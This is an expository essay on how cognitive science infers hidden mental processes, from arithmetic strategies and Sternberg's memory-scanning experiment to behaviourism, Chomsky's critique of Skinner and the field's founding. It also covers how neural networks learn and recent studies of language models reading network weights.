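# Cognitive science and the explanation of artificial neural networks

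## What cognitive science studies and what a neural network is

Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists, neuroscientists, philosophers and anthropologists. Most of its work rests on the hypothesis that minds contain structures that stand for things, and that thinking consists of procedures that operate on those structures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* calls this hypothesis central. Abrahamsen and Bechtel, in *History and core themes*, report that the psychologist George Miller dated the field's birth to 11 September 1956, when several speakers at an MIT symposium treated thought and language as information processing. Other accounts start in the 1970s, when the field acquired its name, a society and a journal.

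Cognitive science tries to explain the workings of the mind, which are hidden even when behaviour is visible. Anyone can observe what a person says and does, and neuroscientists can measure some of what happens in the brain meanwhile, but neither shows how the person arrived at an answer. Computer scientists now face much the same difficulty with machines they built. Chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude run on artificial neural networks, which acquire their abilities through training on examples, and the engineers who train these networks cannot explain how they do most of what they do. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) write in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that computer scientists "have created systems that they do not understand".

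### An everyday case: adding 5 and 7

A representation is an inner state that stands for something and that a system uses to produce its behaviour. For example, a person who hears "five plus seven" and answers "twelve" must have something inside them that stands for the five and the seven while they work out the answer. A computation is a series of steps that turns some representations into others according to a rule. Information processing is a broader term that covers taking in information, storing it, transforming it and acting on the result.

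People can solve 5 + 7 in several ways. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* describes people who recall the answer, people who split the problem (5 + 5 = 10, then 10 + 2 = 12) and people who count on seven steps from 5. Splitting requires a representation of the intermediate 10 and counting requires a running tally, while recall requires neither. All of them end in the same spoken answer, so an observer cannot tell from the answer which computation took place.

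Psychologists therefore look for side effects that would differ between the methods. The classic one is time, since counting further takes longer. *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* recounts an early study in which Groen and Parkman timed people on single-digit sums. First graders took about 410 milliseconds longer for each extra unit in the smaller number, which fits a child who starts at the larger number and counts up. Adults slowed by only 20 milliseconds per unit. That seemed too fast for counting, so Groen and Parkman proposed that adults recall the answer.

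Most specialists came to agree that adults recall the answers to small additions from memory, but this is still disputed. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, argue that adults count, very fast and without noticing, when both numbers are four or less. When one of the numbers is 1, response times rise by 28 milliseconds per unit among the smallest sums but only 7 among slightly larger ones, whereas the recall theory predicts similar increases in both ranges. Chen and Campbell, the psychologists they are answering, see no reason in the same data to give up the recall theory.

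Researchers can record some of the brain's activity during a task, but it can be hard to tell what that activity means. *Temporal order of activations and interactions during arithmetic calculations* describes recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 20 epilepsy patients as they worked through problems such as 8 − 3 + 2. In *Crossroads in the Learning Brain*, Alvarez-Rivero, Peters and colleagues (2026) scanned 34 mothers and 41 children during single-digit addition and a rhyming task. According to one theory, the brain stores arithmetic facts in verbal form, so small sums, which people tend to recall, should produce activity more similar to that seen in rhyming than large sums do. The scans showed the reverse. However, the team had used the size of the sum as a stand-in for the method people used, because it is hard to ask people in a scanner how they solved each problem. The result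 could therefore count against the theory, or the stand-in could have been a poor one.

### How an artificial neural network works

An artificial neural network is a system of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, which comes from training on examples rather than from a programmer. The idea goes back to 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. If such a unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it fires only when both inputs are 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it fires when at least one input is 1.

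Units in present-day networks usually produce a graded output, and a small example shows how they learn. Imagine a unit that scores e-mails as junk. Its first input is the number of times the word "free" occurs, and its second is the number of times the recipient's name occurs. A message arrives with two of the former and one of the latter. If the weights happen to be 0.3 and −0.2, the unit computes

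0.3 × 2 + (−0.2) × 1 = 0.4

A common rule is to pass on the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the output is 0.4. (Some such rule is necessary. Without it, any stack of units would amount to one big weighted sum.)

Now suppose the message really was junk and the right output was 1. The error is 0.6. Training changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and changes it more if the input it multiplied was large. One simple method is to multiply the error by the input and by a small step size, here 0.1, and to add the result to the old weight:

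first weight: 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.42

second weight: −0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = −0.14

With the new weights, the same message scores 0.42 × 2 − 0.14 × 1 = 0.70. The error has halved to 0.3, and another round would halve it again. The second weight has arguably moved the wrong way, since the recipient's name is more likely a sign of honest mail, but training on other messages will move it back. Training uses many examples, and the weights end up at values that work fairly well across all of them.

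A network arranges units in layers, with the outputs of one layer becoming the inputs of the next. There is no correct answer to compare with the output of a unit in the middle layers, so a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error in the network's final output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a network for images, whose first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes while deeper ones combine these into faces or objects. These roles emerge as training reduces the error, without anyone assigning them.

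A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the stages in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words or fragments. A typical program splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and successive layers adjust the list based on the surrounding text. The numbers for "bat" might start out reflecting both animals and sport, and lose the animal part if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed and, as with the junk-mail unit, shifts the weights so that this token would have scored higher. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. To write, the model picks a likely token,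 adds it to the text and runs again.

Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and good replies, ratings from people who compare its answers, and problems that reward working through intermediate steps. The resulting model can answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer, but it is still a set of weights.

### Why the weights do not explain the network

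The junk-mail unit is easy to understand because its inputs have labels. The word "free" counts towards junk, and the recipient's name counts against it. One layer further in, a unit's inputs are the outputs of other units, which have no labels, so a weight of 0.42 on one of these connections means very little by itself.

Different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour in a network. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, took two small networks, shuffled the order of the hidden units and reversed the signs of the weights into and out of half of them. This altered every weight but did not change the function that each network computes. What a network has learned must therefore be something about how its weights work together.

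Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand this code perfectly well. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights. Researchers can inspect all of them and every operation, yet "we cannot say how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog". Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding needs a short description, and that there may not be one. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found anything comparable for the board game Go. Recognising everyday objects may be even harder to describe briefly, because it depends mostly on a large number of particular facts about the world, which the network learns from its examples. *Testing the Tools of Systems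 Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) accepts that a satisfying description may not exist for every network, but considers it reasonable to expect one that is at least shorter than a list of all the weights and activity values.

Recent work shows that weights are partly readable. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (November 2026) gave two leading language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the raw weights of four small networks that play video games. Both models named the right game every time, but dropped to chance when the researchers scrambled the weights. On three games invented by the researchers, Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked, such as which action does what. It relied largely on the input layer, where each weight belongs to a known square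 of the board. Like the junk-mail unit, this layer is easier to read because it is labelled.

Something similar happened with images. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several networks with about 125,000 weights each. Claude's local arithmetic was accurate, but it mistook a network that classified satellite pictures almost perfectly for one trained on photographs of animals. Most of these tests were single runs with one model, so the error rates mean little. The kind of error is still informative, because Claude appears to have guessed a dataset it already knew when it couldn't identify the real one.

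A large number of weights does not by itself make a network opaque. When Astra wrote a network to play the game Breakout, it used only 815 of the 20,486 available weights and left the rest at zero. Goworek and colleagues had two models translate that network back into ordinary code, and both versions chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Networks that learn by training use nearly all their weights and are seldom so easy to translate. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, found the same difference between written and trained networks on a larger scale. Astra, now free to write its own analysis programs, solved all 448 problems in which the weights alone determine the answer. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved weights that came from training, and most of those also depended on how the network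 behaves with real data that Astra could not see. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's diagnosis rather well, because much of what a trained network has learned is about the world and is hard to recognise without looking at the world too.

Liu and Yang's main experiment bears on what kind of access an investigator needs. They trained networks on simulated hospital patients and planted a relationship in the data, such as a risk of death that rises once a laboratory value passes a certain level. Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 attempts when it read the weights of 353-weight networks without tools, but it became unreliable at 3,457 weights. Once it could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when it could see only the network's predictions, so experiments on behaviour were as informative as looking inside. However,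 these were small networks with labelled inputs and simple planted patterns, and a language model has billions of weights.

Outsiders can study many of the leading language models only through their behaviour, because the companies that train them keep the weights and training data private. Ku and colleagues observe that cognitive scientists have been in a similar position with people for some seventy years. They propose applying the field's methods to language models, using the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr devised for brains and computers. It is far from obvious that this will work, because language models learn from different material than children do and towards a different goal. A test that reveals how a person thinks may reveal something else, or not much, about a machine.

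## From behaviourism to hidden mental processes, 1943–1972

The methods that Ku and colleagues want to apply to language models took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, when experimental psychologists in the United States began to make claims about hidden mental processes again. Many of their teachers were behaviourists, who considered such claims unscientific and held that psychology should study only observable behaviour and its causes. Green (1997), introducing behaviourism's founding paper, writes that the movement dominated much of North American psychology between 1920 and 1960.

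### What behaviourism ruled out

*Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, by the American psychologist John Watson (1913), was the founding paper of behaviourism. Many psychologists then relied on introspection, in which trained observers attended to their own experience and reported what it consisted of. Watson complained that this method gave them no way to settle a disagreement. When a chemist fails to reproduce a result, other chemists suspect the apparatus or the purity of the materials, but when a psychologist failed to find the expected number of degrees of clearness in attention, colleagues said that the psychologist was bad at introspecting. Psychologists could not agree on whether there were four sensations of colour or an enormous number, and Watson expected the same arguments to be going on two hundred years later.

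Watson proposed that psychologists stop using words such as "consciousness", "mind" and "imagery". They would instead describe stimuli, the events that act on an organism, and the responses that follow. Once psychology was complete, they would be able to predict either from the other. He had studied seabirds this way, using nests, eggs and young as stimuli, and saw no reason to study people differently.

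The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes a loose sense of the word from a strict one. In the loose sense, a behaviourist is anyone who demands behavioural evidence for claims about the mind, a demand hardly any psychologist would reject. Strict behaviourism holds that inner states have no place in the explanation of behaviour. Its best-known defender, B. F. Skinner, accepted that people have private thoughts but considered them irrelevant to the science. He argued that the environment changes something inside the organism, and this inner change produces the behaviour. If both steps follow laws, then behaviour depends lawfully on the environment, and a psychologist can state that dependence without mentioning the inner change. Skinner added that thinking is itself something people do, so anyone who explains an action by a thought still has to explain the thought.

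The chain argument is sound, but it does not guarantee that anyone can find a law connecting surroundings to behaviour while ignoring the mental processes in between. Critics say that people's responses depend on how they represent their surroundings. However often someone has been rewarded for pointing at ice cream, they will not point at it if they don't recognise it as ice cream, or if they want to hide it from somebody else.

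Some behaviourists had already allowed unobservable factors into their explanations. As Abrahamsen and Bechtel recount, Clark Hull included quantities such as drive in his laws of learning, and Edward Tolman explained how rats find their way by crediting them with "cognitive maps". Behaviourism had little influence on psychology outside the United States. Frederic Bartlett in Britain and Jean Piaget in Switzerland had been studying memory and reasoning all along.

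### The symposium of 11 September 1956

George Miller trained at Harvard in the early 1940s and learned to translate his ideas into behaviourist language. He later dated the birth of cognitive science to one day of a three-day meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on information theory, the mathematical study of communication. In *The cognitive revolution*, Miller (2003) recounts the programme from memory. The first day was about coding, and the second had seven talks.

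Allen Newell and Herbert Simon opened it with the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with J. C. Shaw to find proofs in logic. Its theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logical axioms. One theorem holds that a statement is false if it implies its own negation:

(p → not-p) → not-p

The proof starts from the axiom (a or a) → a. Replacing "a" with "not-p" gives (not-p or not-p) → not-p. The book defines "x → y" as "not-x or y", so "not-p or not-p" can be rewritten as "p → not-p", which gives the theorem (p → not-p) → not-p. For harder cases, the program worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known result of the form A → B and then tried to prove A. Such shortcuts could miss a proof that exists, but they meant the program did not have to try every possible derivation. In a trial that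 Newell, Shaw and Simon reported in 1957, the program attempted the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter and proved 38.

The program's inner steps were symbols in a computer's memory, which anyone could print out and check. This bears on Watson's complaint about introspection, because it meant that people could describe inner processes exactly and publicly, at least in a machine. The 38 proofs do not show whether people prove theorems by the same steps.

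The second talk was about a neural network. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that when one brain cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. Cells that are often active together would then form groups he called cell assemblies. Nathaniel Rochester and colleagues at IBM tested this by simulating a network on the largest computer then available, whose main memory held 2,048 words. Assemblies formed, but they did not yet behave as the theory required.

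Networks of this kind go back to McCulloch and Pitts, who showed in 1943 that a network of their threshold units can compute any logical function. For example, one unit can fire when at least one of two inputs is on, and another when both are. If a third unit with a threshold of 0.5 receives the first unit's output with a weight of 1 and the second's with a weight of −1, it fires when exactly one input is on, because the second unit cancels the first when both are. By 1947 McCulloch and Pitts were designing networks for real tasks, such as turning what an animal senses into movement, as a part of the midbrain does. They chose the connections themselves, whereas Hebb proposed a way for connections to change with experience.

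Victor Yngve then spoke about using statistics on the gaps between words to study grammar, and the linguist Noam Chomsky spoke after him. Chomsky criticised an account of language that had grown out of information theory. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, measured information by the uncertainty that a message removes, so choosing between two equally likely messages takes one bit and choosing among eight takes three. Shannon had analysed written English as a Markov process, which produces a text item by item. The possibilities for the next item depend only on the present state of the process, and the number of states is finite. This suited behaviourists because each word could act as the stimulus for the next. Miller had tried to build on Shannon's analysis but had become frustrated because the probabilities revealed little about the mental processes behind them.

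Chomsky argued that no Markov process can generate English. An "if" calls for a later "then", an "either" calls for a later "or", and a speaker can put one pair inside another, as in "If either the train is late or the bus is full, then we will walk." The grammar sets no limit to this nesting. The state of the process therefore has to record which closing words are still to come, and in what order. Seven opening words, each of them "if" or "either", can form 128 different sequences, so in a process with 100 states at least two sequences must lead to the same state. From then on the process cannot distinguish them, and it will either allow a wrong ending for one or forbid the right ending for the other. The same problem arises with any finite number of states if the sentences are long enough.

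Chomsky concluded that a grammar needs rules of another kind. One such rule builds a sentence from a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Because these phrases can contain further sentences, the same few rules produce nesting of any depth. Other rules, called transformations, rearrange the resulting structures. Miller treated these rules as hypotheses about the mental processes that produce speech, and thought no description of behaviour could replace them. However, nobody utters sentences nested seven deep, and a Markov process with enough states could cover everything people say. Chomsky's argument works only if the grammar sets no limit on nesting and speakers stop for some other reason, such as running out of memory.

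Miller's own talk, which followed one by G. C. Sziklai on the speed of perceptual recognition, was about memory. Miller had found that people can hold seven items in mind at once, give or take two. Abrahamsen and Bechtel use the digits 149217761860 to illustrate how people get round this limit. Twelve digits are too many, but someone who reads them as the years 1492, 1776 and 1860 has only three things to remember. The stimulus is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in how the person encodes it, which depends on what they already know. A psychology that describes the stimulus only from the outside has difficulty explaining this difference.

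In the last talk, John Swets and Theodore Birdsall applied signal-detection theory to perception. A person who often reports hearing a faint tone may have good hearing or may be quick to say yes. Investigators using the theory separate the two by also counting the reports made when there was no tone, so they are again inferring hidden quantities from observed responses.

### Chomsky's review of Skinner

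In 1957 Skinner published *Verbal Behavior*, which tried to explain language in behaviourist terms. Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, objected that the book's central terms have a clear meaning only in the laboratory. In Skinner's experiments, a rat in a box presses a bar and receives a pellet of food, which makes it press more often. If food arrives only while a light is flashing, the rat comes to press only then. The light, the press and the pellet are easy to identify, and their relations follow smooth curves.

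In Skinner's account of conversation, a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. Chomsky pointed out that the person could also have said that it clashes with the wallpaper, that it is hanging too low, or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner would have to say that a different property of the painting controlled each remark. But then the psychologist can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, so the theory cannot predict what the person will say. Skinner also held that the use of a proper name is controlled by the person or thing named. Chomsky objected that he had often said "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without having encountered either.

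The strict laboratory definitions available to Skinner cover almost none of what people say. Chomsky argued that when words such as "stimulus" are defined loosely, they merely disguise the old talk about the mind. In the painting example, the supposed stimulus depends on what the viewer happens to notice, and noticing is a mental process.

Without independent evidence from the brain, Chomsky and Skinner both had only a record of what had happened to a speaker and what the speaker then did. They disagreed about how complicated the relation between those events and the speaker's behaviour is, and how much of it depends on the speaker's internal structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by the age of four or five, children can understand and produce sentences they have never heard. Chomsky took this as evidence for an innate grammar. That is a much stronger claim than his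 objection to Skinner's vocabulary, and the objection does not depend on it.

### How much of a revolution it was

Miller calls these events a counter-revolution, because behaviourism had been the first revolution, but warns that his account is personal and lacks the scholarship that real history requires. He concedes that 1956 was only slightly better than the years on either side. He spoke at the symposium he singles out, and admits that he left it with a conviction "more intuitive than rational" that psychology, linguistics and computer simulation belonged together.

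The historian Margaret Boden, whose list of dates appears in the University at Buffalo's *7±2 Key Dates in Cognitive Science* (2011), begins in 1943 with McCulloch and Pitts and early work on purpose and feedback in machines. This chronology includes neural networks from the start, while one that begins with Newell, Simon and Chomsky can make them look like a later challenge to a science of symbols. Even the programme for the day Miller chose included a neural network, immediately after the Logic Theorist.

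Scholars also disagree about whether behaviourism was overthrown or just went out of fashion. Behaviourists founded one of their main journals in 1958 and another in 1968, so the research continued. *Skinner and Chomsky thirty years later* attributes the neglect of Skinner's account of language to four causes, including intellectual taste and the legacy of the 1960s, and proposes that historians of linguistics reconsider his place. Chomsky could still have been right about the painting, but these causes suggest that the quality of his arguments may not fully explain why so many people accepted them.

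### Sternberg's memory-scanning experiment

By the mid-1960s, psychologists were measuring hidden processes in ordinary laboratory experiments. Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, studied how people look something up in a short list they have just memorised. Eight students each saw a list of one to six different digits, shown one at a time for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second pause and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The student pulled a "yes" lever if it had been in the list and a "no" lever if it had not.

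The students chose the wrong lever in only 1.3 per cent of the test trials, so the mistakes revealed little. The times were more informative. Each extra digit in the list added about 38 milliseconds to the average response, and the averages lay almost exactly on a straight line:

average time in milliseconds = 397.2 + 37.9 × (number of digits in the list)

The formula gives about 435 milliseconds for one digit and 625 for six. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, a process called serial search, and that each comparison takes about 38 milliseconds. The remaining 397 milliseconds cover the steps that don't depend on the length of the list, such as perceiving the test digit and moving the hand.

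He also worked out when the search stops. A person has to check every digit to be sure the test digit is not in the list. If it is in the list, they could stop on finding it, on average about halfway through. If they do, a list of five takes an average of three comparisons for "yes" and five for "no", while a list of one takes a single comparison for either answer. Going from one digit to five should then add two comparisons, or about 76 milliseconds, to "yes" times and four, or about 152 milliseconds, to "no" times, making the slope for "yes" half the slope for "no".

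For lists of two to six digits, the two slopes were nearly equal. With a single digit, "yes" answers were about 50 milliseconds faster. The nearly equal slopes meant that the search appeared to be exhaustive, running to the end of the list even after finding a match. Sternberg suggested that if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the search, it may be quicker to run through the whole list and check once at the end. A second experiment, in which six students kept the same list for well over a hundred trials, gave almost the same slope, 38.3 milliseconds.

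Introspection would not have led anyone to this conclusion. The students reported silently rehearsing the digits, but at 25 to 30 digits per second the search ran about four times faster than silent speech can. Sternberg measured only stimuli, responses and the time between them, so a behaviourist could not have objected to the data. He used them to draw a conclusion about a hidden mental process, which behaviourists had left out of psychology.

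### Why the straight line does not settle the matter

The obvious alternative is parallel search, in which all the comparisons run at once. The observed times rose with the length of the list, and a parallel search could also produce a rise, because comparisons vary in length and the person has to wait for the slowest. Similarly, the average highest roll is 3.5 with one die, about 4.5 with two, 5.0 with three and 5.2 with four, rising by less with each added die. Sternberg calculated the largest increase that independent parallel comparisons could produce, and the observed times rose faster than that.

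He assumed in his calculation that a comparison takes no longer when others are running alongside it. Several psychologists soon dropped this assumption. If the comparisons share a fixed amount of mental capacity, then with three digits each comparison runs at a third of full speed. All three finish after 3 × 37.9 = 113.7 milliseconds, exactly as long as a serial search takes.

The equality does not depend on every comparison running like clockwork. Suppose instead that each comparison may finish at any moment, with a probability proportional to its share of the capacity. The shares always add up to the same total, so the average wait until one of them finishes is the same however many are running. Let that wait be 37.9 milliseconds. When one comparison finishes, the others divide its share between them, and the next wait again averages 37.9 milliseconds. A list of s digits involves s such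 waits, which gives

average search time = s × 37.9 milliseconds

This produces the same line that Sternberg found. If the person answers only when all the comparisons have finished, the times for "yes" and "no" answers also have the same slope. The two accounts describe quite different mental processes but predict the same value for every average that Sternberg plotted.

James Townsend (1971), in *A note on the identifiability of parallel and serial processes*, asked how far experimenters can tell serial from parallel processes, and suggested ways to strengthen the tests. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, reported theorems proving that wide classes of serial and parallel models are equivalent. When response time rises in a straight line with the number of items, this mainly shows that capacity is limited, whatever the reason. Yet many researchers still took it as a sign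 of serial search, often because they thought that explanation simpler. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still described the two kinds of model as "shockingly hard to tell apart".

Behavioural experiments can still show whether mental processes run one after the other or together, which Sternberg's straight line could not. Townsend recommended experiments that slow down two parts of a task separately. Suppose two processes take 100 milliseconds each, and two changes to the task each add 50 milliseconds to a different process. If the processes run one after the other, the total is 200 milliseconds with neither change, 250 with one and 300 with both. If they run together and the person waits for both to finish, the total is 100 milliseconds with neither change and 150 with either one or both, because the delays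 overlap. However, the method assumes that each change affects only one process, which an experimenter may have trouble establishing.

Psychologists have not agreed on how people perform Sternberg's task. *Individual differences in Sternberg's memory scanning task* lists models of serial search, models of parallel search, and models in which people recognise the digit directly without searching. Sternberg has continued to defend serial, exhaustive search, partly by arguing that critics changed his procedure in ways that matter.

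Different people may also do the task differently. In *When Group Means Fail*, Grandy, Lindenberger and Werkle-Bergner (2017) had 32 young adults complete 1,488 trials each over eight sessions. In the first session the group's average times followed Sternberg's pattern, but the data were too noisy to show whether each individual's did. By the last three sessions the individual results were reliable, and Sternberg's model fitted only 13 of the 32 people. Practice may have changed how some of them did the task, so the later results do not prove that the model was wrong about beginners. But they show that an average over many people can look like the result of a single process even when those people do not all use the same one.

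## The field gets its name, its money and its disciplines, 1973–1981

In the early 1970s, the people who studied hidden mental processes still worked in separate departments. Psychologists such as Sternberg timed responses, linguists wrote grammars, and computer scientists wrote programs. They had no agreed name for what they had in common. By the end of the decade they had a name, a journal, a society and a programme of grants.

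### Who named the field

Miller recalls that three names were in use by 1960. His own group at Harvard said "cognitive studies", people at Carnegie Mellon said "information-processing psychology", and people at La Jolla, home of the University of California, San Diego, said "cognitive science". He cites no document, and the date looks a little early. UC San Diego's *Department History* dates the campus to 1961, and Carnegie Mellon did not take that name until 1967. Miller was writing more than forty years later, so he may have the date wrong even if he is right about who used each name.

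The first printed use of the term "cognitive science" is usually traced to Britain. The Science Research Council, a public research funder, had asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review artificial intelligence (AI), and in 1973 it published the *Lighthill Report* together with replies from other scientists. Lighthill divided the subject into advanced automation, computer-based study of the nervous system, and "building robots", a label he stretched to cover most work in between, including computer chess. He considered the first two worthwhile, though disappointing so far, and saw little value in the third.

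Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a chemist and physicist by training who had moved into theoretical psychology at Edinburgh, agreed with Lighthill that the main justification for AI was what it could reveal about human thought. But he thought Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware. An engineer can open up a computer to examine its circuits, but to understand how it works, he also has to study the logic of its software and the meaning of its programming languages. Psychologists ask the corresponding questions about people. Longuet-Higgins predicted that for some time the most valuable work in AI would express theories of mental abilities as programs. A program has to spell out every step, and its defects show as soon as someone runs it.

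Longuet-Higgins then suggested that AI might enrich all the sciences that bear on human thought and perception. He called these the "cognitive sciences" and grouped them under mathematical, linguistic, psychological and physiological headings. He added that the singular "cognitive science" might be better, since in the end nobody could treat any of these subjects in isolation. He gave AI no heading of its own because he saw it as a tool for the other subjects.

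*What future for cognitive science(s)?* (Dellantonio and Pastore, 2023) traces the idea of a single science of cognition to this passage, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) credits Longuet-Higgins with coining the term. When *Antedating of "Cognitive Science"* (Shapiro, 2022) pointed out the 1973 example, the earliest in the Oxford English Dictionary was from 1975. Both accounts of the name could be true, since people in La Jolla could have used the phrase for years without printing it.

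The other replies to Lighthill show how unsettled the subject was. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, called AI "a rather pernicious label to attach to a very mixed bunch of activities". Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, wanted a theory of how intelligent systems work "wherever they may be found". He compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test ideas about airflow. He hoped for a theory of intelligence that would apply to both people and machines, as aerodynamics applies to both birds and aircraft. Longuet-Higgins, by contrast, valued programs for what they revealed about people. The new field included supporters of both aims.

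### The journal's first issue

The journal *Cognitive Science* began in January 1977, according to the entry *Cognitive Science, Volume 1, 1977* in dblp, a database of computing research. The Cognitive Science Society's *About* page gives 1976. Manera and Tirassa (2010) date the field's formal recognition as a discipline to the journal's first appearance.

The first issue had 123 pages and opened with a two-page piece by Allan Collins called "Why Cognitive Science". Daniel Bobrow and Terry Winograd then described KRL, a computer language for representing knowledge, in 44 pages. Winograd had already written a program that discussed and moved toy blocks on a simulated table, and this was probably the "working model" of language comprehension that Longuet-Higgins had called AI's most impressive achievement. Wendy Lehnert wrote about how people and computers answer questions. This is difficult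 for a program because it has to work out what a question is for. Someone who asks "Do you have a light?" wants a light, so answering "yes" is not enough.

Andrew Ortony and Richard Anderson contributed ten pages on memory and definite descriptions (phrases such as "the author of *Hamlet*"). The issue ended with Goldstein and Papert's 40-page *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* (1977). They complained that outsiders saw AI as an attempt to make computers appear intelligent. They described AI as the study of intelligent processes, and its main method as "the use of computers to build precise models of cognitive theories".

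So computers and the representation of knowledge took up 111 of the 123 pages. Later issues that year were more varied. Stephen Kosslyn and Steven Shwartz simulated visual imagery, Mark Steedman wrote about verbs and time, and R. Bhaskar and Herbert Simon studied problem solving in engineering thermodynamics. But none of the 15 titles in the first volume mentions the brain or human cultures. Judging by its journal, the field in 1977 consisted of AI, psychology and linguistics.

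### How the Sloan plan grew from AI to six disciplines

Much of the money came from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private American funder. According to Miller, who influenced these events, by 1976 the foundation had finished a successful programme in neuroscience, then a new field. Two of its vice-presidents, Steve White and Al Singer, thought the next step was to bridge the gap between brain and mind. They called this step "cognitive science" and set up a special programme to explore it.

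Miller heard about the plan in 1977 from Kenneth Klivington, a member of the foundation's staff. As Miller remembers it, Klivington had been talking to Marvin Minsky and others at MIT and was thinking of recommending that the foundation invest in AI. Miller argued, "shamelessly" as he put it, that the money would then be spent on computers and that AI was only part of a much larger movement. The timing helped because the foundation was then sensitive to the accusation that it had become part of MIT's endowment. Miller proposed including at least six disciplines: psychology, linguistics, computer science, neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy. The foundation accepted his proposal.

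The list of disciplines therefore came partly from an intellectual argument and partly from a negotiation over money. Miller calls the division into these fields convenient for institutions but intellectually awkward. He says each field had inherited its own way of looking at cognition and had progressed far enough to see that some of its problems depended on problems that traditionally belonged to another field.

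In 1978 the foundation brought together a committee from several fields to summarise the state of cognitive science and recommend what to do. The committee met once, in Kansas City. Its members knew their own subjects and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After hours of discussion they grew unwilling to judge one another's disciplines. In the end each member summarised their own field, and the editors, Samuel Jay Keyser, Edward Walker and Miller, "patched together a report". A second committee of experts reviewed the report, and the foundation accepted it.

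This is evidence against a single science having existed by 1978, because some members of the committee should then have been able to assess work across it. *Stabilizing cognition*, a later article in *Theory & Psychology*, discusses the report in response to critics who hold that the cognitive revolution changed only the words psychologists used. The article argues that the field's founders institutionalised "cognition" in a way that let different groups practise it differently. The way the report was assembled fits that description, since each contributor could write about cognition as their own discipline understood it.

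The foundation gave grants to several universities on condition that they use the money to promote communication between disciplines, which had been lacking in Kansas City. One of the smaller grants went to Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell Medical School, and Miller credits it with starting cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain carries out mental processes. The foundation also supported a journal, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (1979), which publishes articles alongside comments from other researchers. The grant helped pay for editorial work and computer searches for suitable authors and commentators. Interdisciplinary seminars and symposia flourished for several years, but the foundation did not follow up the programme.

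### What each discipline brought

Psychologists asked what steps people go through when they perceive, remember or solve a problem, and looked for evidence in errors, response times and choices. Miller singles out *A Study of Thinking*, which Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin published in 1956, because it took the idea of mental strategies seriously. In one of its tasks, people faced 81 cards that differed in the shape, number and colour of their figures and in their number of borders, with three possible values for each feature.

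Suppose the experimenter is thinking of the rule "red crosses" and shows a card that fits it, with two red crosses and one border. The participant has to discover the rule by pointing to other cards and hearing whether they fit. A careful participant changes one feature at a time. Three red crosses with one border also fit, so the number doesn't matter. Two green crosses with one border don't fit, so the colour matters. Two more choices, testing shape and borders, reveal the whole rule. Other people gamble by changing several features at once, which can be quicker or much slower. The experimenter can identify the strategy from the order of the choices, even though everyone may end up with the same rule.

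Linguists wanted to know what speakers must know to produce and understand sentences that are new to them. Their evidence was mostly speakers' judgements about what a sentence can mean and whether it is acceptable. Chomsky compared "John is easy to please" with "John is eager to please". The two differ by one adjective, yet in the first other people please John, and in the second John pleases them. Any English speaker can report this difference, though few could explain it. A speaker's representation of a sentence must therefore contain more than the order of its words, because the order is the same in both.

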